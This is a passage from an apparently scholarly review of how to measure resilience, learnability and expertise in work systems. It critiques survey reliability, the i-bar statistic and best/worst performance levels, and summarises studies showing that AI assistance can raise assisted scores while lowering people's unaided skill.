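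Most of the evidence on reliability is Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 when people who rate some items highly also rate the others highly. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* (Tierra-Arévalo, Pardo-Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.914 for a 36-item version at a Spanish construction firm. Alpha also increases with the number of items, so 36 items of equal variance can reach that value with an average correlation of only 0.23 between them. Only 13 people answered, and 12 of them worked in risk prevention. Alpha does not show whether the same people would give the same answers a month later, or whether managers and site workers would agree.

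Safi and colleagues warn against averaging items without a factor analysis, which checks whether items grouped together actually vary together. Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues carried one out. They removed 18 of their 47 items, and the remaining 29 formed four groups that matched Hollnagel's potentials, each with an alpha above 0.8. They then confirmed the four groups on the same data that produced them, which is a much easier test than using a new sample.

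In these studies, "validation" usually means checking the content of the questions. In *Measurement of resilience potential* (2020), which Hollnagel co-wrote, Chuang, Ou and colleagues revised a version of the Resilience Assessment Grid for emergency departments until they judged its validity satisfactory. In the "validation study" *The application of the Resilience Assessment Grid in outpatient clinics* (2024), Safi and colleagues had experts review a Danish questionnaire for use in Australia and then collected answers from 14 people. Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues even count agreement among experts as evidence of criterion validity. Experts can agree that a question is important without knowing whether high scorers cope better in a crisis.

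Falegnami and colleagues want to make scores comparable between organisations by means of the Rasch model, which psychologists use for tests of ability. Its equation is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − τₖ

Here *Pₖ* is the probability that an organisation gets rating *k* on an item, θ is the organisation's potential, δ is the item's difficulty and τₖ is the threshold for that rating. If the right-hand side equals 1, rating *k* is about 2.7 times as likely as the rating below it. The model places organisations and items on one scale, so it can account for some items being harder than others. The researchers tried it only on simulated data. It would not correct for the difference between a hospital with strong reserves and one whose staff are merely optimistic.

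### Predicting performance in a later disruption

The main objection to leading indicators is that there is little evidence that they predict how a work system will perform during a disruption. The hospital and construction studies of 2025 and 2026 do not answer this objection, because they include no later disruption. Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues call for repeated surveys at several sites with at least 30 people each. Such surveys would show whether scores are stable, but to test whether the scores predict performance, researchers would also have to record how the sites coped with a disruption.

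Lematta, Graham and colleagues, in *Resilience in Human–AI–Robot Teams* (2021), connected patterns of teamwork with responses to disruption, but in only two teams. Each team of three people carried out reconnaissance missions with simulated combat vehicles in Minecraft. When a vehicle broke down in the first mission, the two teams had similar relaxation times. In the second mission, when one vehicle could suddenly see only three blocks ahead, Team A's relaxation time was 278 seconds and Team B's was 841.

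The researchers then used the Hurst exponent to measure how regular each team's turn-taking was during a mission. A value of 0.5 indicates a random series, and a lower value means that increases tend to be followed by decreases. Team A scored 0.389 and 0.295 in the two missions, and Team B scored 0.476 and 0.426. Lematta and colleagues suggest that resilient teams may keep control of their organisation throughout a mission, and that researchers should therefore measure teamwork in normal conditions too.

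This is a reasonable idea for a larger study, but the comparison provides almost no evidence for it. The researchers selected the two teams because one had responded well and the other badly. With only two teams, a measure unrelated to resilience would still rank them correctly half the time. The missions also contained disruptions, so the scores do not describe purely normal work.

In a doctoral dissertation, Huber comes closer to the right design by correlating an industrial company's resilience factors with how long its key performance indicators took to recover. Data from a single company cannot show whether the relationship holds elsewhere. Unless the factors were rated before the disruptions, the correlation also does not test whether they predict recovery.

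A convincing study would apply the test from the earlier emergency department example to many similar units, such as all the control posts of a national railway. Researchers would score each post before a storm that affects them all. They would then compare the scores with an outcome that someone else had measured, such as lost punctuality and the time taken to restore it, allowing for how hard the storm hit each post. They should also check whether the indicator predicts this outcome better than the number of staff on duty and the post's usual punctuality. If it does not, the railway could use those figures instead.

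The number of posts matters more than the number of people who fill in questionnaires. The researchers would need about 47 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level. With the twenty emergency departments in the earlier example, they could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more, which would be surprisingly strong for a survey score.

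Managers could also spoil the test by acting on the results. If a post gets a low score and its managers bring in more staff before the storm, it may cope well, and the indicator will seem wrong. Researchers could keep the scores secret until afterwards, but that would be hard to justify if a score suggested danger. They could instead give the scores to a randomly chosen half of the posts. The other half would show whether the indicator predicts performance, and the difference between the halves would show whether managers can use it to improve performance.

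## Learnability: how fast and how evenly people master a way of working

A new tool or a reorganised control room can improve a work system only once people have learned to use it. Learnability is how quickly and evenly they come to work well with it. Hoffman and several co-authors proposed a measure of learnability, called i-bar, that needs only the results of the fastest and slowest learners in a group. They also interpret i-bar as evidence of resilience, but that interpretation is much harder to justify.

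### Counting trials to a criterion

Software researchers agree that learnability matters but disagree on what it means. *A Survey of Software Learnability* (Grossman, Fitzmaurice and Attar, 2009) examined 88 papers that used the word, drawn from a leading conference and a journal, and found that 45 did not define it. Of the rest, 17 used it to mean performance on first use, the most common meaning, and 8 used it to mean change in performance over time. Grossman and colleagues therefore separate initial learnability, how well people perform at the start, from extended learnability, how their performance changes with use.

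To count trials to criterion, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one practice attempt and what standard the learner must reach. For the cyber protection team's software, a trial could be one attempt to map a practice network with 200 devices and paths. The criterion, which is a metric in Hoffman's sense, could be a map with at least 180 of them. Someone who finds 120, 165, 171 and then 186 reaches the criterion in four trials.

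The number of attempts people need to show mastery depends on what the evaluator requires. A person with an even chance of success on every attempt needs six attempts on average to succeed three times in total, but 14 to succeed three times in a row. The number also depends on who takes part. Grossman and colleagues list experience with computers, the interface, the subject matter and similar software as relevant. A tool may seem easy to learn because the participants already knew a rival product.

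Trials to criterion cannot show why someone learned slowly. To identify the reasons, Grossman and colleagues developed a "question-suggestion" method, in which an expert sits beside the learner, answers questions and offers suggestions. In their user study, this method revealed significantly more learning problems than the usual method of asking people to think aloud.

### What an average learning curve can hide

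Trainers often plot a group's average score on each trial instead. The curve typically climbs quickly and then levels off, which suggests that people learn gradually, but the average can follow this curve even if no one in the group learns that way.

Suppose five people fail every trial until they discover how to filter the network data, then succeed on every trial from that one on. They make the discovery on trials 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and each discovery raises the group's success rate by 20 percentage points, until it reaches 100% on trial 12. The average curve rises more and more slowly, although each person went from always failing to always succeeding in one step.

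In *The Learning Curve* (2004), Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined data from individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in standard conditioning and maze experiments. Each animal's performance usually rose abruptly, often in nearly a single step, and the smooth group curve was a product of averaging. They concluded that researchers cannot estimate the speed of learning from a group curve and should instead record when each animal begins to respond. Trials to criterion is likewise measured separately for each individual.

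*Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the warning that average learning curves can misrepresent individuals to the 1930s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early caution by the psychologist William Estes that the same mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual ones. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks on which the group curves were almost perfectly smooth. On each task, a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants, and the rest improved in steps. In *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, four of eight climbers improved gradually, two or three improved suddenly and one did not improve.

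An average learning curve can misrepresent how individuals learn, even when everyone learns smoothly. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of surgical knot tying over 69 repetitions, most individual curves fitted a model with one phase of improvement, but the group curves fitted a model with a fast phase and a slow one. A mixture of quick and slow learners would produce this result, because the quick ones account for most of the early gain and the slow ones for most of the later gain. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* reports a similar effect in simulations, where averaging people who each improve at a constant relative rate yields a curve whose relative rate of improvement slows down.

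Even so, averaging remains common. Cochrane and Green (2021) write that earlier research on perceptual learning had "overwhelmingly" combined data across people or trials. *Application research of learning curve in the training of pharmacists* pools all its trainees into one cumulative curve and concludes that "the trainee" has mastered prescription review by the 700th prescription. A pooled curve cannot show how many trainees had done so. The curve's published equation also keeps rising until about the 960th prescription, which does not fit mastery by the 700th.

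Individual counts can't be given for people who never reach the criterion. *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood* sorted participants' learning curves into five groups, and the largest consisted of people who did not learn. Leaving such people out makes a method look easier to learn than it is, so it is better to report them separately, for example as "not reached after 20 trials".

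### The i-bar statistic

Hoffman, Marx and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement for evaluating the learnability and resilience of methods of cognitive work*, reduce a group's trials to criterion to a single number. They take the mid-range, which is the point halfway between the fewest trials and the most, and invert it:

i-bar = 2 / (fewest trials + most trials)

The highest possible value is 1, when everyone reaches the criterion on the first trial. Suppose people need between 2 and 10 trials to learn an old mapping tool, and between 3 and 5 to learn a new one. The old tool's i-bar is 2/12, or 1/6, and the new tool's is 2/8, or 1/4. The new tool scores higher because its slowest learner needs half as many trials, even though its fastest learner needs one more.

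The formula reflects speed better than evenness. A third tool whose learners need between 5 and 7 trials would have the same i-bar as the old tool, 1/6, although its range is 2 trials instead of 8. The formula also uses only the two extremes, so nearly all of the old tool's other users could have needed 2 trials, or nearly all 10, without changing i-bar. An evaluator who reports i-bar should therefore also report the fewest and most trials, and preferably every person's count.

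### One number, three readings

Hoffman and colleagues call i-bar a "conjoint measurement scale" because they use it to evaluate the sensitivity of the performance measure behind the criterion, the learnability of the work method, and the method's resilience.

Sensitivity is how well the measure distinguishes better work from worse. If the criterion for a network map were only 20 of the 200 devices and paths, everyone would probably pass on the first trial with either tool, and i-bar would be 1 for both. That result could mean the tools are superb or the test is trivial. An i-bar close to 0 is also ambiguous, since the tool may be bad or the criterion unreasonable.

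To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator has to vary the tool and the criterion separately, as in this invented comparison.

| Criterion | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 devices and paths | 1 | 1 |
| 180 of 200 devices and paths | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Only the higher criterion can separate the tools. Similarly, in conjoint measurement, a method from measurement theory, researchers combine several levels of each factor and use the order of the results to construct a scale for each. A single i-bar, from one group with one tool and one criterion, does not contain enough information to construct such scales.

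If even the slowest learner soon masters a method, this shows only that people can learn a known task under conditions that the trainers chose. Ordinary practice stays inside the competence envelope, so it does not test resilience as Hoffman and Hancock later defined it. Quick mastery by everyone may seem to indicate resilience because it means that the method does not depend on exceptional people and that an organisation could quickly train replacements in an emergency.

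An earlier definition of resilience does not support the reading either. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010), a report for the US Air Force, defines resilience as the ability to recover from a destabilising perturbation. Trials to criterion contain no such perturbation unless someone disturbs the work during practice. The report also states that measuring resilience must go well beyond the traditional measures of individual performance, but i-bar uses the results of just two individuals or teams.

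Fast learning can even reduce flexibility. According to Hoffman and Feltovich, people whose initial learning is harder can become better at applying what they know to new situations. People who start with a simplified version of a complex topic may keep serious misunderstandings. Their report also cites research on simulated drone crews, in which team training worked best when it included disruptions, even ones that rarely occur in real work. Adding disruptions would probably increase the number of trials and lower i-bar. By contrast, a mapping tool that hid the whole process behind one button could score a perfect 1 but leave its users helpless when the button failed.

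An evaluator could test resilience more directly by letting people reach the criterion, making an unannounced change that their training did not cover, and counting the trials they need to reach the criterion again. The following figures are invented.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed at first | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| i-bar at first | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Trials needed after the change | 6 to 14 | 2 to 6 |
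| i-bar after the change | 1/10 | 1/4 |

People learn method A in fewer trials, but those who learned method B recover from a change in fewer trials. The number of trials needed to recover resembles relaxation time, but is measured in trials instead of seconds, and is reasonable evidence of resilience to that kind of change. Choosing by the first i-bar alone would have led to the wrong method for a job in which such changes are likely.

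### A model of trials to criterion

Part of the difference between a fast learner and a slow one is luck. To estimate how much, an evaluator needs a model of how trials to criterion vary, and Hoffman has used the negative binomial distribution. It gives the probability that a person needs exactly *n* trials to achieve *r* successes, when each trial succeeds with probability *p*:

P(n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

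Practice stops at the *r*-th success, so the last trial must be a success. The other *r* − 1 successes can fall anywhere among the first *n* − 1 trials, so there are C(n − 1, r − 1) ways to place them. The rest of the formula is the probability of any one such sequence.

Suppose the criterion is two good maps and each attempt has an even chance of producing one. A person finishes on the fourth trial by making exactly one good map in the first three trials and another on the fourth. There are three such sequences, each with a probability of 1/16, so the probability of finishing on the fourth trial is 3/16. The average number of trials needed is *r*/*p*, which is 4.

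In this example, a quarter of people would finish in two trials, while 19% would need more than five. A trainer might well call the first group talented and the second slow, although everyone had the same chance on every trial.

This version of the model keeps *p* constant, so it describes people who are not learning. It is a useful baseline because results that vary no more than it predicts are weak evidence that people learn at different speeds. The model can describe learning only if *p* rises with practice. Hoffman later added a logistic growth equation, which describes improvement that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

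### Comparing the best and worst performers

In their 2010 article on universal metrics, Hoffman and colleagues compare a new way of working with the old one by looking at the best and worst performers. They define six levels, based on how well these performers achieve the main goals of the task.

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minimal | The range of results is indistinguishable from the old one |
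| 1 | Mixed | The new best beats the old best, but the new worst is below the old worst |
| 2 | Improved | The new worst beats the old worst |
| 3 | Good | The new best beats the old best |
| 4 | Excellent | The new worst beats the old worst, and the new best beats the old best |
| 5 | Superior | The new worst beats the old best |

They argue that the best and worst results are both informative, so neither should be treated as an aberration and averaged away. The best performer shows what is possible with the new method, and the worst may reveal a problem with training, staff selection or variability in the work. Beginners' scores with a new tool also do not follow a normal distribution, so an average and a standard deviation may describe them badly.

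They also argue that real operations often depend on one or two people or teams. If 20 nurses learn to use a new infusion pump and only the slowest learner is on duty tonight, the average nurse's skill is of little help to the patient. This is a good reason to look at the worst result, but it does not show that the worst result in a small test reliably predicts the worst in the workforce.

Hoffman and colleagues accept that evaluating by extremes is risky, because the outcome depends on one or two performers. This risk is part of what they call the Designer's Gamble. They foresee that evaluators may try to exclude poor performers afterwards, for example by claiming that "they were sick", but expect this to be obvious. Writing down the grounds for exclusion before the test would be safer.

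Suppose people using an old mapping tool find between 140 and 180 of the 200 devices and paths. The table shows the level of each of eight hypothetical replacement tools, treating a difference of one as negligible.

| New tool | Worst | Best | Definitions met | Most sensible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 141 | 179 | 0 | Minimal |
| B | 120 | 190 | 1 and 3 | Mixed |
| C | 155 | 180 | 2 | Improved |
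| D | 140 | 192 | 3 | Good |
| E | 150 | 190 | 2, 3 and 4 | Excellent |
| F | 182 | 196 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Superior |
| G | 160 | 170 | 2 | None fits well |
| H | 130 | 170 | None | Worse |

The overlap for tools E and F is harmless if the evaluator awards the highest level that a tool meets. But that rule would make tool B "good", because the definition of level 3 does not mention the worst performer. The label would hide the problem that level 1 is meant to expose. Tool G counts as "improved" although its best user does worse than before, and tool H, whose best and worst users both do worse, has no level.

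Small changes to the definitions would fix this. Level 2 could require that the best result be no worse than before, and level 3 that the worst result be no worse. A further category could cover methods that lower the best result, the worst result, or both, without raising either. Tool G would still need its own label because it helps the weakest users and holds back the strongest.

Ranking level 3 above level 2 is also a policy choice. A research laboratory might care most about what its best people can achieve, but a hospital buying infusion pumps should probably prefer the tool that helps its weakest users. No single ranking suits both, which supports Trent and Hoffman's later rejection of universal metrics.

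The levels can show changes that i-bar does not. In the earlier example, learners needed 2 to 10 trials with the old tool and 3 to 5 with the new one. Fewer trials are better, so the worst result improved and the best got worse, as with tool G, but i-bar shows only a rise from 1/6 to 1/4.

### How group size changes the extremes

The fastest and slowest results depend on how many people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very fast or very slow, even with the same tool and the same kind of people.

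Suppose the criterion is one success and each trial succeeds with probability 1/2. The chance that a person needs more than *k* trials is (½)ᵏ, so the chance that all *m* people in a group finish within *k* trials is

(1 − (½)ᵏ)ᵐ

In a group of five, the chance that everyone has learned is 24% after two trials and 51% after three, so the slowest learner needs a median of three trials. The fastest learner almost always needs only one. These results give the following typical values.

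| People in the group | Median trials for the slowest | i-bar if the fastest needs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2/5 |
| 20 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 7 | 1/4 |

Increasing the number of people from 5 to 50 halves i-bar, even when the tool stays the same. A company that tested one tool on five volunteers and another on a whole department could easily choose the wrong one. The range also depends on sample size, which is an input to the formulas for the range's distribution in Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Distribution of the Sample Range of Discrete Random Variables*.

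The simplest fix is to compare groups of equal size. If the data come from one group of 5 people and another of 50, the evaluator can repeatedly draw five people at random from the larger group, calculate i-bar each time and average the results. This removes the bias, but the i-bar of any single group of five still varies by chance. In the example above, the slowest learner would need no more than two trials in about 24% of groups of five, which nearly always gives an i-bar of at least 2/3. In about 15% of groups, the slowest learner would need six or more trials, which gives an i-bar of 2/7 or less.

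The evaluator could get a steadier measure by replacing the fewest and most trials with the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are 1 and 4 trials in this example. The result would be 2/5 in any large group. In a group of five, though, the 90th percentile depends almost entirely on the slowest person, so this method needs more participants. It also leaves out the slowest tenth, the people Hoffman and colleagues most want evaluators to notice.

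A third option is to fit a distribution to everyone's results and use it to predict the extremes for a standard group. When the criterion is one success, the estimate of *p* is the number of people divided by their total number of trials. If 50 people need 100 trials in total, *p* is 1/2, and the slowest of a standard group of 20 would typically need five trials. This method uses all the data, but its predictions will be wrong if the model fits badly, as a constant *p* would if most people learned at once and a few never did.

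Group size also affects the universal levels. Suppose a company has records for 90 people who used the old method and tests a new one on 10 others. Assume the new method makes no difference, the two groups are equally able and no two people have the same score. The chance that the old group contains both the best and the worst of all 100 people is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81%. In each of those cases the new method's worst result beats the old method's worst, so a useless change would usually earn at least level 2, "improved".

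Equal groups reduce the problem, but with ten people in each, a useless method would still have about a 26% chance of reaching level 4, "excellent". Level 0, which covers results indistinguishable from the old ones, should catch such cases, but Hoffman and colleagues' article on the levels gives no test for deciding when results are indistinguishable. Level 5 is much stronger evidence, because the chance that all ten new scores would beat all ten old ones by luck is 1 in 184,756.

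### Use and validation

Hoffman's group first presented i-bar at a conference, in *The Metrics Problem in the Study of Cognitive Work* (2009), and expected it to suit studies of any training or intervention. No other group appears to have published a study that uses or validates it. Trent and Hoffman also left it out of their later measures for the mapping tool, where they assessed learnability through users' feedback instead of a count of trials.

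Researchers could validate i-bar as a measure of learnability by calculating it for several tools from small pilot groups, then recording how long later intakes of staff take to become competent with each tool. The pilot groups should be the same size, and a second pilot group for each tool would show whether i-bar is repeatable. They should also compare i-bar's predictions with those of the average number of trials, which is just as easy to calculate and uses every learner's result. I-bar would be worth adopting if it were better than the average at predicting which tools leave some staff far behind.

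## Whether the work builds and keeps expertise

A person can learn to use a tool in an afternoon and still be years away from expertise in the job. A new member of the cyber protection team might reach the criterion with the mapping software on the third trial, yet not know which open port would worry an experienced colleague. An evaluator who measured only trials to criterion would count this as a success. To find out whether the work makes people better at the job or lets their existing skills decay, an evaluator has to follow them for longer and test them without the machine.

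### From apprentice to expert

Proficiency scaling measures how far each person in a workforce has progressed towards expertise. Hoffman takes the names of the levels from the craft guilds. An apprentice works under supervision, and a journeyman does the ordinary work alone. An expert makes unusually accurate judgments, can handle rare and difficult cases, and is the person colleagues consult. Years of service are a poor guide to these levels, because someone can spend twenty years on easy cases. A better assessment combines a career history, scores on cases of graded difficulty, and colleagues' reports of whom they would turn to with a hard problem.

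On ordinary cases, HEAT scores may hardly separate a journeyman from an expert. The difference shows near the edge of the competence envelope, which is why expertise matters for resilience. Klein's fire commanders could act quickly because they had seen so many fires. If a machine that handles the routine work fails or meets a new kind of case, someone has to take over the work that demands the most experience. People also have to notice when the machine is wrong. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) argues that expertise complements generative AI only if workers know enough to scrutinise its output.

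A work system can run short of expertise because experienced people lose their skill or because newcomers never acquire it, and evidence that one is happening does not show that the other is.

### Testing people without the machine

Four kinds of test are useful, and each leaves something open.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance before and after a period of use | Whether skill changed over the period | Whether the machine caused the change, unless a comparable group worked without it |
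| Retention test after a delay | Whether people still have the skill weeks or months later | Whether they can apply it to anything new |
| Transfer test on unfamiliar cases | Whether they understand the work well enough to adapt | How they would cope with other kinds of novelty |
| Time a workforce takes to produce an expert | Whether the organisation can replace the experts it loses | Which of the many changes over those years made the difference |

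The delay in a retention test should match how long people go between uses of the skill on the job. A pilot who lands by hand twice a year needs to retain the skill for six months, so a test on the day of training would be far too easy. Because each test also gives people practice, an evaluator who wants results at one month and at six months should test different people each time. A transfer test for the mapping team could use a network full of industrial controllers, if none appeared in training.

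The time needed to produce an expert matters most to an organisation and is the hardest to measure, because the tools will probably change before the first trainees finish. If training takes five years, a control room that loses three experts a year to retirement needs 15 people in training. If a new tool slows training to eight years, the same 15 trainees yield fewer than two experts a year. Output can stay level for years, hiding the shortfall, because most of the old experts are still at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, which is that records of AI use make it much easier to see people using skill they already have than to see new skill forming.

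### Higher scores with AI, lower scores without it

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2025, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school that had placed them in classes at random. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions and teachers' advice in its instructions and gave hints instead of answers.

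The table adds the researchers' estimated effects to the average of the classes without AI. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A HEAT score taken with the machine on would therefore have ranked GPT Base above books and notes, but it ranked below them on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Asking the students would not have shown the effect on their learning, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

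Bastani and colleagues think exam scores probably fell because students relied too heavily on GPT Base, rather than because its mistakes misled them. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but scores did not fall significantly more on the problems where it made more logical errors. The most common message students sent it was a request for the answer.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar reversal among programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

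In Shen and Tamkin's study, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The median number of errors people encountered was one with AI and three without. The AI group was also slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group without AI did better on the quiz, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by encountering and resolving errors. If so, counting every error against a trainee penalises some of the practice that builds skill.

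Shen and Tamkin give the quiz gap as 17%, which matches the averages reported by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works (50% with AI and 67% without). But they also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is much larger than in the Turkish study, where "17%" is a relative fall that amounts to 5.4 percentage points. It is also less certain, because with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 7 points out of 27.

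How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who had it do all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took only two or three minutes longer. Participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to run an unaided test. In their first pilot study, about 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

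Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether assisted scores predict later unaided ones. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in three phases. Nobody had AI in the first or last phase, but most could get AI help at a small cost in the middle one. Predictions of final speed based on middle-phase speed were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for people who had used AI, and too low by 0.15 for the rest. These errors are modest compared with both groups' averages of between 3 and 4 a minute, but they run in opposite directions, so comparing people by assisted scores would overstate the skill of AI users relative to the others. People with access to low-cost help also ended up slower than those who never had access, taking 112 seconds a puzzle rather than 92, with about the same accuracy.

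Random assignment meant that the Turkish classes and the two groups of programmers differed beforehand only by chance, so access to AI is the best explanation for the later gap. But the tests measured only part of expertise. Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to a very similar practice problem, and all three teams tested people within minutes or hours, so none of them measured retention over months or transfer to a truly unfamiliar case. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) rightly warns that such results do not establish durable loss of skill. They show that people learned less from practice, not that they lost skill they already had.

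### Polish endoscopists after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

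| Period | AI system | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An evaluator who compared only the last two rows would conclude that AI had improved detection by 2.9 points, although both rates were below the original one and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefits when they compare it with unaided work by doctors who are already used to AI.

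The fall is fairly clear, but its cause is not. No similar centres continued without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the biggest falls, which would also happen if those centres had just had an unusually good three months. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

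Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days and might have searched less carefully when it was off because they had grown used to its help. If so, their attention could recover soon after they stopped using AI altogether.

In a separate Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the last rate was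 hardly better than the first.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, at 95% confidence. That range excludes a lasting fall as large as the 31% drop in odds estimated in Poland, though the two teams counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Their result is less reassuring for the beginners, whose final phase came on average some 17 months after their first. Nobody can tell whether AI held them back, because the study had no equally inexperienced group without AI, which might have improved over that time.

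### When people kept what they learned

When a call centre's AI assistant breaks down, the outage is an unplanned version of the unaided test. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15%. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, during outages the agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who had never had it, so they had apparently learned some of the answers. They could not have prepared for the outages, since these were unplanned. The agents were handling the centre's usual mix of questions, so the result is better evidence of retention than of transfer.

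Help from a machine can also lead to learning, depending on how it is designed. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by 1.85%. Like GPT Tutor, this help was meant to teach, not to do the work on request.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Autor and colleagues that comes closer to real expertise than the student trials do. Practising patent lawyers worked with AI for three months, and their assisted drafts improved. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better than the control group on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The average alone would have hidden this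 split, as average learning curves can.

Yao's own study measures unaided skill through programming contests that prohibit AI. It links the practice records of 10,419 users of an open website to results in elite contests. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted gained skill more slowly, unless they also appeared on the elite contests' rosters. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better team scores. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than avoid it. That is plausible, but Yao could not observe AI use and inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Programmers who were improving without AI would show some of the same signs.

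### The will to keep learning

Skill takes years to build, so people's willingness to continue matters as much as what they learn in one session. Trent and Hoffman's question about motivation is therefore also about expertise. Besides asking people how they feel, an evaluator can watch whether they practise voluntarily or persist with a hard problem when they are free to give up.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured persistence. People solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

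| Last three problems | With AI earlier | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI helped weak participants pass that test. This removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment used an unaided pretest, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped more than people who never had it, but this comparison may also be biased because they chose how to use the AI.

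The evidence that brief AI use reduces later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces persistence. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of motivation. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may skip a fraction problem out of annoyance and still want to become a better nurse or programmer. To measure that motivation, researchers would have to follow people at work for months and record how much training they choose to do.

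### When a lost skill does not matter

If the machine is always there and always right, it is hard to see why anyone should mind that people can no longer do its job. Few people regret being unable to extract a square root by hand. A simple calculation shows how strong this objection can be. Let *M* be performance with the machine, *U* the unaided performance of people who have come to rely on it, and *B* the performance of people who never had it. If the machine is available for a share *a* of the time, it raises average performance when

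aM + (1 − a)U > B

With invented scores of 95 for *M*, 50 for *U* and 80 for *B*, the average score exceeds *B* if the machine is available more than two-thirds of the time. At 99% availability, the average is 0.3 points lower than it would be if people used the machine but kept their old ability.

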